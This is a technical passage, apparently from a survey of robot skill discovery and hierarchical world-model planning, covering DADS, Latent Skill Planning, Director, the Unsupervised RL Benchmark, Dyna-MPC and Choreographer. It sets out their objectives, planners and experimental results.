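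Suppose a robot has four skills and moves left while running one of them. The model gives this movement a probability of 0.6 under the skill that is running, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 under the other three. The average of the four is 0.2, and 0.6 is three times the average, so the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the model gives the movement a probability of 0.9 under all four skills, the reward is zero, even though the prediction was better. The maximum reward with four skills is log 4, about 1.39, which the robot gets when the model gives the movement zero probability under the other three.

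With this estimate of p(s′ | s), the average reward in DADS is no longer a true lower bound on the mutual information, because any error in the estimate pushes the average up. The estimate also assumes that every skill is equally likely in every state. Sharma and colleagues considered this reasonable for walking, where they wanted every gait to be usable from anywhere. Drawing a new skill at every step would make the assumption true, but when they tried it, the agent learned no useful skills.

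The preference for predictability shaped the behaviour. A simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah learned several ways of running forwards and backwards. The reward discouraged flips because their landings are hard to predict. Ant rarely turned over, and a simulated humanoid, which falls easily, learned gaits that kept it upright.

### The planner

The model that helped to compute the reward in pre-training then serves as the planner's world model. The planner runs MPPI inside an MPC loop, with skill vectors in place of actions:

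1. Draw a batch of plans, each a short sequence of skill vectors.
2. Imagine each plan by applying q one environment step at a time, holding each skill vector for the full skill length, and score the rollout with the reward function of the task.
3. Average the plans by MPPI at a temperature of 0.1, so that a plan that scores 0.1 higher gets 2.7 times the weight.
4. Repeat these steps a few times around the new average. Then run the first skill for its full length and plan again.

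Sharma and colleagues used different settings for dense rewards, which change at every step, and sparse rewards, which the agent gets only near the goal:

| | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Skills per plan | 1 | 4 |
| Skill length (environment steps) | 10 | 25 |
| Planning horizon (environment steps) | 10 | 100 |
| Plans per batch | 50 | 200 |

With a dense reward, the planner picked the one skill that looked best over the next ten steps, then picked again ten steps later, rather than composing a sequence. With ten rounds of refinement, each choice took 50 × 10 × 10 = 5,000 one-step predictions. Sharma and colleagues smoothed the four-skill plans by making each later skill vector 90% a copy of the one before, so most sampled plans were close to "keep going this way for 100 steps". That suits open ground, but would be a poor way to search for a route around a wall.

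### Walking to a goal

The main tests used Ant on open ground. The robot had 200 environment steps to approach a goal drawn from a 30-by-30-metre square around its starting point, and the dense reward was the negative of its distance to the goal. The measure of success, Δ, was the robot's average distance to the goal over the episode divided by its starting distance. A robot that stood still would score 1, and one that walked straight to the goal at a constant speed and arrived on the last step would score about 0.5.

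The model-based baselines all used PETS, then a leading method, which plans over single actions with a group of one-step models. They differed in the data that trained the models:

- The random baseline learned from random movements.
- The weak oracle learned from its own planner's attempts to reach random goals, drawn from the same distribution as the test goals.
- The strong oracle practised on one fixed goal, and the test used that same goal.

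Only the random baseline was as ignorant of the task as DADS. DADS clearly beat all three, including the strong oracle.

A longer planning horizon can't explain this result, since PETS planned 20 environment steps ahead and DADS only 10. More likely, DADS did better because nearly everything its planner could pick was a working gait, whereas PETS had to find one by searching over motor commands in an imperfect model. The comparison with the strong oracle somewhat favours DADS, because DADS had a long pre-training phase and the oracle started from scratch.

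Planning worked better with a continuous two-dimensional skill vector than with 20 separate skills. The continuous skills covered more directions, and the direction of travel changed smoothly with z, which suits a planner that averages skill vectors.

### Predictable skills against merely different ones

Sharma and colleagues compared DADS with DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), a 2018 method by Eysenbach and colleagues, to test whether predictability itself mattered. DIAYN trains a classifier to recognise the skill from the state and rewards the policy when the classifier succeeds. Its skills must end up in different places, but a single skill may take a different path each time.

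When the robot ran the same skill repeatedly, its position varied much more with DIAYN's skills than with DADS's. Sharma and colleagues froze each set of skills and trained a meta-controller to choose a skill from the set every ten steps. The meta-controller learned to reach goals with DADS's skills but not with DIAYN's. Since it uses no skill dynamics model, the difference must come from the skills. Making skills predictable evidently helps even an agent that doesn't plan.

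In the same experiment, a meta-controller trained to choose among the same skills did about as well as the MPPI planner. However, it needed another 200,000 environment steps (1,000 full episodes) for each goal, while the planner needed no additional steps.

DADS was also compared with a goal-conditioned policy, which receives the goal as an input and needs no planner. That policy was trained on goals up to 10 metres away in each direction, and both methods were tested on goals 5 to 30 metres away. DADS performed about as well within the training range. Beyond it, the goal-conditioned policy suddenly got much worse, while DADS declined gradually.

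With a sparse reward of 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere, the goal-conditioned policy didn't learn to navigate. DADS did about as well as with the dense reward for goals up to about 20 metres away. Such a limit is expected, because if none of the 200 imagined plans reaches the goal, they all score zero and MPPI weights them equally, so nothing guides the search toward the goal. The planner can only find goals that its imagined rollouts reach within 100 steps, unless the robot happens to move closer first.

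### What the coordinates contributed

These results depend on two pieces of help, and both come from the robot's coordinates.

The reward is a known formula on coordinates, so DADS needs no reward predictor, and a score can be wrong only if the predicted position is wrong.

The other is what Sharma and colleagues called the x-y prior. They restricted the skill dynamics model to the robot's x and y coordinates, so that only differences in horizontal movement earned a reward. All the Ant comparisons above used skills trained this way, and DIAYN's classifier had the same restriction. The prior made DADS's skills even less variable, but it left the model predicting only position, so a planner using it couldn't score a task such as raising a front leg.

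The prior matters because mutual information ignores distance. Four skills that hold the robot in slightly different poses score the same log 4 as four gaits that carry it across the room, provided the model can distinguish the poses. Poses are also easier to learn. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained DADS and DIAYN on Ant without the prior, and both learned to pose in place, even with five-dimensional skill vectors. By contrast, the original DADS paper reports locomotion skills even without the prior, though with more variable paths. Park and colleagues also object to the prior because someone has to know in advance which dimensions matter, and the agent then neglects every skill that doesn't involve moving around.

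The Ant agent was trained on the assumption that its future tasks would be about position, though not about any particular positions. So the results don't show that an agent can discover useful skills without any information about what they are for.

### One step at a time

Holding a skill for 10 or 25 steps reduces the number of choices in a plan but not the number of predictions, because DADS's model predicts one environment step at a time. The sparse-reward planner therefore chained 100 predictions for every plan.

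With the x-y prior, the error in Ant's predicted position grew more slowly than the distance travelled. Without the prior, it grew faster, but still less than exponentially. This is partly because training selects skills whose effects the model predicts well. The model also predicts the change in position without taking the global coordinates as input, so a mistake in the imagined position doesn't affect the next prediction. Position errors therefore add up, as they do when the stretching factor L is 1, instead of multiplying.

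Later methods used a longer time scale. *Skill-based Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains its model to predict the outcome of a whole skill at once. *Long-Horizon Planning with Predictable Skills* (Gürtler and Martius, 2025) uses an objective, derived from DADS, that rewards skills for ending in a predictable state.

### Twenty hours on a real robot

The original DADS discards its data after every round, which is practical only in simulation. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) modified it to learn from stored experience and called the result off-DADS.

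Reusing stored experience causes two problems. First, the reward depends on q, which keeps changing, so stored rewards go out of date. Off-DADS recomputes them with the latest q whenever it reuses a step. Second, q should predict what the current skills do, but the stored steps come from older versions of those skills. Off-DADS therefore weights each step by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy, and limits the weight to between 1/10 and 10. This correction is incomplete because the older policy also visited different states. A short memory of 10,000 steps reduces this mismatch.

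Off-DADS needed fewer samples than DADS on every simulated robot tested. The largest gain was on Ant with the x-y prior, where off-DADS needed about a quarter of the 16 million steps that DADS took to reach the same level. In the "zero-shot" results, the planner needed no practice on a new goal, but the skills it used had taken millions of steps to learn.

The real robot was D'Kitty, a small quadruped with 12 motors. Two D'Kitty robots trained at first in a walled area of four by four metres, but later only one did, to avoid collisions. The experiment took three days, including 20 hours of training, and used about 300,000 environment steps. The robots learned to stay upright within the first hour. They developed a regular gait after five or six hours and could walk reliably in different directions after about 16 hours.

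Afterwards, Sharma and colleagues ran randomly chosen skills for ten seconds each. The robot covered 2.17 metres on average and fell in one of 20 trials. They then gave the skills to the same kind of planner, which steered the robot to a goal box without further training. They show this last step in pictures and video but report no success rate, so the method can work on hardware, but we don't know how often.

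The robot did all this without a task reward, but it needed other help. Five motion-capture cameras tracked its position, and the skill dynamics model again used only x and y. People had to set the robot back on its feet, tighten screws and sometimes replace motors. As it got better at walking, it ran out of room, so the team cut the episodes from 200 steps to 60. Training ended before the reward had levelled off.

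### Where DADS stands now

DADS is now mostly a baseline, and its skills usually do badly in mazes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization*, found that DADS and DIAYN hardly got past the first corner. They also tested whether each method's skills could reach given goals without further training:

| Method | Point robot in a large maze | Ant in a large maze |
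|---|---|---|
| DADS | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| DIAYN | 13.0% | 4.3% |
| METRA (better of two variants) | 78.2% | 45.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 81.1% | 50.7% |

Zhang and colleagues used a formula instead of DADS's planner to choose the skill for each goal, so the table is not a fair test of DADS as a complete system. Even with the planner, though, DADS would probably have done poorly, because its skills covered so little of the maze. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) found that DADS and DIAYN got only halfway down another maze, shaped like a tree.

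METRA (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaces mutual information, which ignores distance, with a measure that grows with the number of steps needed to get from one state to another, so skills that go further earn more reward. It also learns a map of states in which each skill vector is a direction. To reach a goal, the agent takes the skill that points from its current state to the goal on this map, without using a planner. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) used DIAYN and METRA to represent the main families of skill discovery.

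DADS is also hard to use with camera images. Park and colleagues left it out of their image-based tests because its model would need to predict the entire next image, which takes too much computation. A model that predicts in a latent space avoids that computation.

DADS's planning method has lasted better than its way of learning skills. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a sampling planner to search over skill vectors, but it learns the skills by compressing recorded four-step action sequences. Its world model predicts latent states from images, and the planner scores each plan by its predicted latent distance from an image of the goal, so the method needs neither coordinates nor an x-y prior. With Ant in a maze and goals two cells away, average success across three world models was 0.4% when planning over raw actions and 38% when planning over skills. With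 goals four cells away, planning over skills succeeded 6% of the time. Unlike DADS, the method needs recordings of a robot that already moves sensibly.

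## Latent Skill Planning and Director: choosing skills inside a Dreamer model

DADS scored its imagined outcomes with a formula over coordinates, which a robot with only a camera can't use. Dreamer's reward predictor scores latent states, so it also works with images. Latent Skill Planning and Director both add a level of skills to Dreamer, but they choose skills differently. Latent Skill Planning simulates candidate skills before each choice and takes one of the best. Director trains a meta-controller on imagined rollouts, and the meta-controller then picks skills without further simulation.

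### Searching for the skill, learning the actions

Search adapts easily to a new reward but struggles with many motor commands at once, while Dreamer's actor has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2020) combines the two. In its agent, LSP, a planner searches for a short skill vector, and a learned policy turns that vector and the latent state into actions.

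LSP chooses a skill like this:

1. Encode the latest observation into a latent state.
2. Draw 16 skill vectors of three numbers each.
3. For each one, let the policy act inside the world model for ten steps. The score combines the predicted task rewards with a critic's estimate of the return after that.
4. Refit the sampling distribution to the four best skill vectors, as CEM does, and draw again, for four rounds in total.
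5. Draw a skill from the final distribution, run it for ten steps and search again.

Each choice of skill takes 16 × 4 × 10 = 640 one-step predictions, compared with 5,000 for DADS with a dense reward. The skill length and the planning horizon are both ten environment steps, so in this setting LSP plans only the next skill rather than a sequence, and uses the critic to estimate the rewards after it.

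A search this small is enough only because the skill vector is short. Xie and colleagues consider this a key limitation, because more complex behaviour might need longer skill vectors, and CEM would then need too much computation.

### Making the skills distinct

If the policy earned only task rewards, it could learn to ignore the skill vector, and the planner would have nothing to choose between. Like DADS, LSP therefore rewards mutual information between the skill and the states that follow. It uses the other way of writing the same quantity:

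I(z; s₁…s_K | s₀) = H(z | s₀) − H(z | s₀, s₁…s_K).

The last term is small if the imagined states s₁ to s_K make it easy to tell which skill was running. LSP trains a network q, the backward skill predictor, to predict the skill from s₀ and those states, and gives the policy an extra reward of log q(z | s₀, s₁…s_K). The version in DADS requires averaging over many random skills from every starting state, which takes much more computation.

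The term H(z | s₀) is large when the agent uses a wide range of skills. CEM tends to reduce that range by narrowing its distribution around the best candidates, so Xie and colleagues add random noise to the distribution's mean.

A policy can also earn the extra reward with skills that barely differ. It could lift one foot 9 cm for one skill and 10 cm for another, and otherwise move identically, and the backward predictor would tell the skills apart perfectly. Xie and colleagues added noise to the predictor's input states to make such small differences harder to detect. In an example without this noise, the robot turned clockwise whichever skill it ran.

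LSP trains all its parts together:

1. Train the world model and reward predictor on recorded experience.
2. Starting from recorded states, run CEM to find promising skills and let the policy carry them out in the world model.
3. Use these imagined rollouts to train the backward predictor, the critic and the policy. The policy's reward is the predicted task reward plus the extra reward for being recognisable.
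4. Act in the environment, store the results and repeat.

Unlike DADS, LSP trains its skills on a task from the start, so its experiments test whether skills learned on one task are useful for another, rather than whether an agent can prepare for tasks it knows nothing about.

### Locomotion and transfer

The single-task tests used simulated robots that had to walk, run, hop, get up from the floor or reach a target. In three of the tests, the agent saw only camera images. Xie and colleagues compared LSP with Dreamer, with two variants that picked skills at random, and with HIRO, an older two-level agent that learns its high-level policy without a world model. Over three random seeds, LSP matched or beat Dreamer on every task and beat HIRO on every task where they tested both. It also clearly beat the random variants, so choosing skills by search helped. On the task of getting up and walking,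 LSP learned more slowly without the mutual information term, but still faster than Dreamer.

In the first transfer test, a four-legged robot practised getting up and walking, then had to walk to a goal. LSP reached a reward of 500 after 70,000 steps on the new task, while Dreamer needed 130,000. A version of LSP with a frozen policy did as well or slightly better, so the gaits evidently carried over unchanged and the agent only had to learn which ones to use.

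HIRO levelled off at a much lower reward in a second transfer test, from walking to reaching a goal. Xie and colleagues concluded that its learned high-level policy had overfitted to the first task. But HIRO also lacks a world model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. A fairer test would have trained a meta-controller in LSP's world model with LSP's skills.

The biggest difference came in a task with a sparse reward. The robot first spent 500,000 steps learning to walk forwards among random obstacles. It then had to find a target behind a cove-shaped row of obstacles, where walking straight towards the target led to a dead end. For this task, Xie and colleagues increased the skill length to 30 steps and the planning horizon to 120, so each plan held four skills and each choice took 7,680 predictions. After 70,000 steps LSP reached the target every time, while Dreamer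 never came close.

Planning probably contributed little to this success, at least at first, because the reward predictor has no example of a reward until the robot first finds the target. But a robot that holds each skill for 30 steps wanders much further than one that varies single actions, and in the early trajectories LSP moved all around the obstacles while Dreamer stayed near its starting point.

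### Director: choosing a goal instead of a gait

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) splits the agent into two learned policies, a manager and a worker. Every eight steps, the manager picks a goal, a latent state for the agent to reach. The worker picks actions based on the current state and the goal. The manager is a meta-controller, and the goal takes the place of the skill vector.

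A latent state in Director has 1,024 numbers, too many for the manager to set one by one. Director therefore trains an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses a state and a decoder network that reconstructs it. The compressed version is a code of eight symbols, each with eight possible values. The manager makes only eight choices among eight options, but can select any of 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, codes. The decoder then turns the chosen code into a full latent state g for the worker.

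The worker's reward measures how similar the next latent state s is to g:

r = (g · s)/m², where m is the larger of the two vectors' lengths.

This equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, multiplied by the shorter length divided by the longer one. If s has the same direction as g but twice its length, the reward is 0.5. The reward reaches 1 only when the two vectors are identical. With the plain cosine, the worker could stay near the origin of the latent space, where a tiny movement can point it in any direction. Hafner and colleagues also tried the negative distance between the two vectors, which worked substantially worse.

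The worker receives no task reward. The manager receives the task reward plus an exploration bonus, which is the autoencoder's error when it compresses and reconstructs the new state. The autoencoder trains on the agent's own experience, so it reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. Director rescales both the task reward and the bonus, and gives the bonus a tenth of the task reward's weight.

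Both policies learn from the same imagined rollouts, each 16 steps long. For the manager, Director keeps every eighth state and adds up the rewards in between, so the manager chooses only two goals per rollout. For the worker, it cuts the rollout into two eight-step pieces with one goal each. Critics estimate the rewards that come later, which lets the worker learn to approach goals more than eight steps away. The manager often picks the most distant goal that the worker can reach.

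### Mazes from a first-person camera

In the main test, a four-legged robot had to find a fixed place in a maze using a 64 × 64 first-person image and its body sensors. The walls had different colours to help the robot recognise where it was, and each episode lasted 3,000 steps, or one minute. HIRO had solved such mazes earlier, but it received the coordinates of the robot and the goal, and a reward for getting closer. Director received no coordinates, and it received a reward only while the robot was at the goal.

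Hafner and colleagues compared Director with DreamerV2 and with Plan2Explore, an agent that earns a bonus where several learned models disagree about what will happen next. Over five random seeds, Director learned to reach the goal reliably in all four mazes, while DreamerV2 succeeded only in the smallest. Plan2Explore made some early progress there but moved so chaotically that the robot often flipped over.

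In a second set of tasks, the agent moved a square across coloured pads and earned a reward only after stepping on all of them in the right order.

| Number of pads | DreamerV2 | Plan2Explore | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sometimes finds the order | Much better than DreamerV2 | Learns the task |
| 4 | Fails | Earns some reward | Learns the task |
| 5 | Fails | Struggles | Learns the task |
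| 6 | Fails | Fails | Learns the task |

Director needed both the goal code and the exploration bonus. When the manager chose all 1,024 numbers directly, the agent still did surprisingly well in some environments but failed where rewards were sparser. In the ant maze, the agent learned only when the manager received the bonus. Giving the bonus to the worker as well made the results worse because the ant's leg movements became chaotic.

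Better exploration may explain much of Director's advantage. In *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics*, Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues (2024) repeated the pad tasks with three, four and five pads, but first gave every agent a million steps of experience collected by Plan2Explore. With the rewards already in the data, Director no longer outperformed DreamerV2. The paper also tested the agents on games where they have to find keys, open doors or fight monsters. Director did best in one of these games but failed to learn the others.

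On standard benchmarks, which rarely require long-term planning, Director learned many tasks even though its worker never received the task reward. When Hafner and colleagues gave the worker some task reward, Director matched DreamerV2's performance, which suggests that goals alone are too coarse for some fine control.

People can also inspect Director's choices, because the world model can decode a goal into an image. In the video game Pong, the manager chose goals that showed a higher number on the scoreboard, and the worker learned how to win the points.

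### What search costs and what it saves

| | LSP | Director |
|---|---|---|
| What it picks | A vector of three numbers | One of 8⁸ goal codes |
| Skill length (environment steps) | 10 | 8 |
| One-step predictions per choice | 640 | None |
| Reward for the low-level policy | Task reward and recognisable skills | Similarity to the goal |
| Chooser after a change of reward | Same search with new scores | Manager needs retraining |

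Director's choices take little computation because the manager and decoder each run once every eight steps. Training Director takes 20% more computation than training DreamerV2. LSP has to run its search at every choice, and also during training.

Search takes extra computation but isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, Xiang and Liu (2026) replaced the high-level search in a two-level planner with a small network and left the world model unchanged. The planner wasn't a Dreamer agent, and it still searched for the individual actions. Choosing subgoals became more than 100 times faster, though whole runs became only 1.28 to 4.39 times faster. The success rate rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three of four tasks and stayed the same on the fourth. The network may have done better because it had learned to imitate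 changes of state that occurred in recordings, while the search could pick any subgoal that scored well under the model.

LSP can keep its planner when the reward changes, but it isn't a zero-shot method. Its reward predictor and critic are still fitted to the old task, and it has to correct them before its planning scores are much use. In the second transfer test, Xie and colleagues sped this up by recalculating the rewards of stored experience with the new task's reward function, which works only if that function is a known formula. Director would have to retrain its manager, but it could do so in imagination and might be able to keep its worker, which never depended on the task reward. Hafner and colleagues report no test of this kind.

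LSP makes each choice using a chain of ten predictions, or 120 in the cove task, so prediction errors can affect every choice. Director makes no predictions when it acts, but any poor behavior its policies learned from inaccurate 16-step rollouts remains until further training removes it.

As with DADS, longer skills don't shorten these chains, because both world models predict one step at a time. If Director held each goal for 80 steps, a rollout with two choices of goal would need 160 consecutive predictions. Hafner and colleagues suggest learning a model that predicts over longer intervals. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, point out another drawback of the one-step model, which is that Director's latent state contains the same details however long a goal lasts, because the world model trains separately from the manager and worker.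 They trained a model on whole skills instead, and in navigation tasks its states needed less information as the skills got longer, because details of the robot's body no longer mattered.

### Successors in the Dreamer line

Director's manager learns one task, so it can't handle a goal it first meets after training. *Dr. Strategy* (Hamed, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with an agent that groups the latent states it has visited into a fixed number of "landmarks". One policy learns to travel to any landmark, and another learns to reach goals a short distance away. Given an image of a new goal, the agent finds the nearest landmark in latent space, travels there and switches to the short-range policy. It does this without searching over imagined rollouts or training further. In a maze of nine rooms, it reached 94% of the goals, compared with 28% for a version of Director that Hamed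 and colleagues adapted to take goals as input. With 25 rooms, the figures were 67% and 27%. Much of the gain came from training the short-range policy only on nearby goals, since the landmarks hardly helped without this. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm had to move objects, the agent reached only 19% of the goals, while LEXA, an earlier Dreamer-based agent without landmarks, reached 24%.

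Other successors keep a learned manager or give the higher level its own model. *DHP* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) trains a manager to split a distant goal into nearer and nearer subgoals until the worker can reach the first one. It solved 99% of the paper's 25-room tasks and took 4.6 milliseconds per plan. An earlier method that searches for subgoals with CEM had solved 82%, but the two methods also differ in other ways. *Hieros* (2023) keeps Director's goal code and worker reward, but each level trains its own world model on sequences of states from the level below.

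THICK, an agent built by Gumbsch and colleagues, goes further by letting its higher-level model skip ahead. Part of the lower-level latent state changes only at important moments, such as when the agent picks up a key or opens a door. The higher-level model predicts the situation just before the next such change, the time until then and the reward the agent will collect on the way. In the planning version, a tree search over these jumps picks a subgoal, and CEM then finds actions that lead towards it. Gumbsch and colleagues tested this version on simulated robot-arm tasks after training the models on a million recorded steps. It earned more reward than PlaNet on the three tasks with sparse rewards or long horizons, but the extra level made no notable difference on a short task with a dense reward.

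## Dreamer agents pre-trained without rewards: Dyna-MPC and Choreographer

LSP and Director learn their skills with a task reward. If the task is given only after pre-training, the agent starts fine-tuning with a world model, an actor, a critic and perhaps some skills. The world model is still useful because the agent's body responds to actions as before. It's less clear what to do with the actor and critic, because they were trained to maximize an exploration bonus that no longer counts.

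### The Unsupervised RL Benchmark

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, introduced a standard test for this situation, the Unsupervised RL Benchmark. It has three simulated bodies with four tasks each:

| Body | Tasks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane | Stand, walk, flip, run | Dense |
| Quadruped, a four-legged robot | Stand, walk, jump, run | Dense |
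| Jaco, a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper | Reach a target at the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right | Sparse |

In pre-training, an agent spends up to 2 million environment steps with one body and receives no task reward. The experimenters save copies after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps. Each copy then trains for 100,000 steps on a single task with the reward. Agents receive either numerical states, such as joint angles, or camera images.

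A score of 100% means matching an ordinary agent trained on that one task for 2 million steps. To solve the benchmark, a pre-trained agent has to do as well with a twentieth as many steps on the task.

Laskin and colleagues tested eight pre-training methods from three families. The first family rewards the agent for reaching states it predicts badly, the second rewards it for visiting varied states, and the third, which includes DIAYN, trains distinguishable skills. All eight methods used the same underlying learner, which had no world model. The best methods scored 40–70%. Most lost another 20–50% when learning from images, and the skill methods did worst overall.

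Laskin and colleagues compared three families of pre-training methods on three bodies with two kinds of input, and in 9 of these 18 cases scores stayed flat or fell with longer pre-training. They suspected that this was partly due to the fine-tuning method, which copied the pre-trained weights and continued training with the new reward.

### Exploring with a world model

Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues got different results when they repeated the image version with DreamerV2 in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022). They combined DreamerV2 with seven pre-training methods and with purely random actions. This time, all three families improved overall with longer pre-training. The researchers' explanation is that a world model learns about the environment itself, whereas without one, everything the agent pre-trains depends on the exploration reward.

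The exploration method Plan2Explore trains five networks to predict the encoding of the next image from the current latent state and action. Its reward is the variance of the five predictions, which tends to be high where the agent has little experience. Computing this reward requires no real image, so the agent can use the world model to practise reaching places it has never visited.

Latent Bayesian Surprise (LBS) rewards the agent with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latent state that the encoder infers from each new image and the one that the dynamics predictor had predicted. The agent therefore seeks out events that its world model predicts badly. Calculating the divergence requires an image, which imagined states lack, so the agent also trains a network to estimate the surprise in those states.

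### Which parts to keep

Rajeswar and colleagues tested which of the pre-trained parts were worth copying into the fine-tuned agent, averaging over all their pre-training methods. They settled on these rules:

| Part | Dense rewards (Walker, Quadruped) | Sparse rewards (Jaco) |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Keep and continue training | Keep and continue training |
| Actor | Keep and continue training | Start again |
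| Critic | Start again | Start again |

Keeping the world model improved performance the most, and keeping the critic always made it worse. The critic had learned to estimate future exploration rewards, which differ from task rewards in scale and meaning.

The actor helped slightly on Walker and a lot on Quadruped, where nearly every movement earns some reward, so an actor that already moves around quickly gets useful feedback. It hurt performance on Jaco because an exploring arm tends to move far from its starting pose, where it's usually further from the target than an arm that moves randomly.

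To test whether sparse rewards were the reason, Rajeswar and colleagues varied the size of the rewarded area around Jaco's targets. The smaller the area, the more the pre-trained actor fell behind a new one. The rule therefore probably applies beyond robot arms, but using it requires knowing how sparse the reward is before fine-tuning starts.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2022) reached a partly different conclusion in *EUCLID*. Their agent reads numerical states and extends TD-MPC, a planning agent whose world model has no decoder. They found that reusing the pre-trained world model and actor helped on every body, including Jaco. Reusing the critic and even the pre-trained reward predictor helped on some bodies and gave the best overall score. They couldn't explain why networks trained on exploration rewards should help with a task.

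One possible reason is that TD-MPC trains its encoder together with the reward predictor and critic, so the three may work better together. Dreamer's critic trains separately from the world model, so the agent can discard it without affecting anything else. Both papers support keeping the world model, but whether to keep the actor and critic seems to depend on the agent and the task.

### Dyna-MPC

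Rajeswar and colleagues also added a planner for fine-tuning, Dyna-MPC, which searches through the world model before every action. The name combines MPC with Dyna, Richard Sutton's 1991 scheme for learning from a model's simulated experience. It chooses an action like this:

1. Encode the current image into a latent state, and start from the previous plan, shifted by one step.
2. Draw 512 sequences of five actions from a normal distribution around that plan. Let the actor propose about 26 more.
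3. Predict the outcome of each sequence with the world model. Compute its return V from the predicted rewards and the critic's estimates, blended as in Dreamer's training.
4. Keep the 64 sequences with the highest returns and weight each one in proportion to exp(0.5V).
5. Set the new plan to their weighted average and refit the spread, but never let it fall below 0.1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 12 rounds, then draw the first action from the final distribution and execute it.

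Dyna-MPC's planner is close to the hybrid of MPPI and CEM that Keshavarz and colleagues tested on a legged robot, but it also uses the actor's proposals. Choosing each action takes about 32,000 one-step predictions, roughly 50 times as many as LSP needs to choose a whole skill, because Dyna-MPC searches over sequences of motor commands.

Meanwhile, the actor and critic keep training on imagined 15-step rollouts, with rewards from a predictor that learns from the new task. TD-MPC also combines an actor with a planner, but it trains the actor and critic on stored real experience. Dyna-MPC can train them entirely in imagination, so it makes more use of the pre-trained world model.

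The planner depends heavily on the critic because it looks only five steps ahead. At a discount of 0.99, five steps of a constant reward make up about 5% of the total return, and the critic has to estimate the rest. If Dyna-MPC kept the critic from pre-training, the search would mostly favour plans that lead to unfamiliar states.

### From 18% to 94%

The table gives the average scores on the image version after 2 million steps of pre-training, where there was any, and 100,000 steps of fine-tuning:

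| Agent | World model | Pre-training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQv2 | No | No | 17.66% |
| DreamerV2 | Yes | No | 28.16% |
| Disagreement, the best method in the original benchmark paper | No | Yes | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore | Yes | Yes | 76.59% |
| Plan2Explore, keeping only the useful parts | Yes | Yes | 83.07% |
| The same with Dyna-MPC | Yes | Yes | 88.86% |
| The same with LBS instead of Plan2Explore | Yes | Yes | 93.59% |

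About 48 of the 76 percentage points between DrQv2 and the best agent come from pre-training DreamerV2 with Plan2Explore. Choosing which pre-trained parts to keep added 6.5 points, Dyna-MPC added 5.8 and LBS added 4.7. Searching at decision time with Dyna-MPC therefore helped, but much less than pre-training the world model in the environment.

The 39.0% for Disagreement is relative to the original benchmark's image-based experts, while the best agent's score is relative to DreamerV2 after 2 million steps on each task. The choice of reference makes little difference, since swapping them would give Disagreement about 38% and the best agent about 95%. These scores are averages, and results vary more between tasks. The best agent reached 121% on Walker's flip but only 71% on Quadruped's run.

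### What fine-tuning still had to learn

Rajeswar and colleagues also tried zero-shot planning. They trained a reward predictor on pre-training data with the rewards filled in, although the benchmark's rules don't allow a reward predictor before fine-tuning. An MPPI planner then used the predictor and the world model, without an actor or critic, to simulate 1,000 plans of 15 steps in each round.

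After 100,000 steps of training from scratch, the planner did better overall than DreamerV2 but was still weak. It generally improved after fine-tuning, so its short horizon can't explain the whole shortfall. Even then it did worse than an actor and critic, especially on Quadruped. This test included only agents that had explored using Plan2Explore.

Part of the problem was the world model's predictions. Rajeswar and colleagues compared its predictions along an expert's trajectories before and after fine-tuning. The more fine-tuning had changed the predictions on a task, the worse planning with the old model tended to do relative to planning with the new one (correlation −0.62). Two million steps of exploration evidently hadn't taught the model enough about the movements some tasks required.

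A separate test measured how much having to learn the reward during fine-tuning hurts performance. Agents with a pre-trained reward predictor had no significant advantage on Walker or Quadruped, but did better on Jaco. An agent can easily learn a dense reward in 100,000 steps, but when rewards are sparse, it first has to find one.

The benchmark also favours world models because the environment hardly changes between pre-training and fine-tuning. To see how much this matters, Rajeswar and colleagues fine-tuned agents on walking tasks with delays, noise and altered leg lengths that were absent during pre-training. The pre-trained agents still outperformed agents trained from scratch for 100,000 steps. With mild or moderate changes to Quadruped, the pre-trained agent even outperformed a DreamerV2 agent trained for a million steps in the altered environment.

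### Choreographer: 64 regions of latent space

Dyna-MPC plans over single actions. Rajeswar and colleagues also tested two skill methods, DIAYN and APS, but these explored less and fell behind on Walker and Quadruped. Skill methods like these need to find new states, but they reward the agent most for behaviour that is already easy to recognise.

*Choreographer* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) separates collecting data from learning skills. An exploration policy or a set of existing recordings supplies the data for a DreamerV2 world model. Choreographer then learns its skills inside the world model, so it never has to try them in the environment during pre-training.

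Choreographer first divides the latent space into 64 regions, with one skill for each. A network compresses the recurrent part of each latent state to 16 numbers, and the closest vector in a codebook of 64 becomes the state's code. A decoder learns to reconstruct the state from that code. States with the same code form a region, and their code is the region's skill vector z.

A codebook trained this way often ends up using only a few of its codes. The popular codes keep moving to fit the data, while the others never match anything and so never improve. Choreographer gives every skill the same amount of practice, so unused codes would waste much of its training. Mazzaglia and colleagues solved this with code resampling:

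1. Note which codes have matched no state for 200 training batches in a row.
2. Replace each of them with a compressed state from the latest batch.
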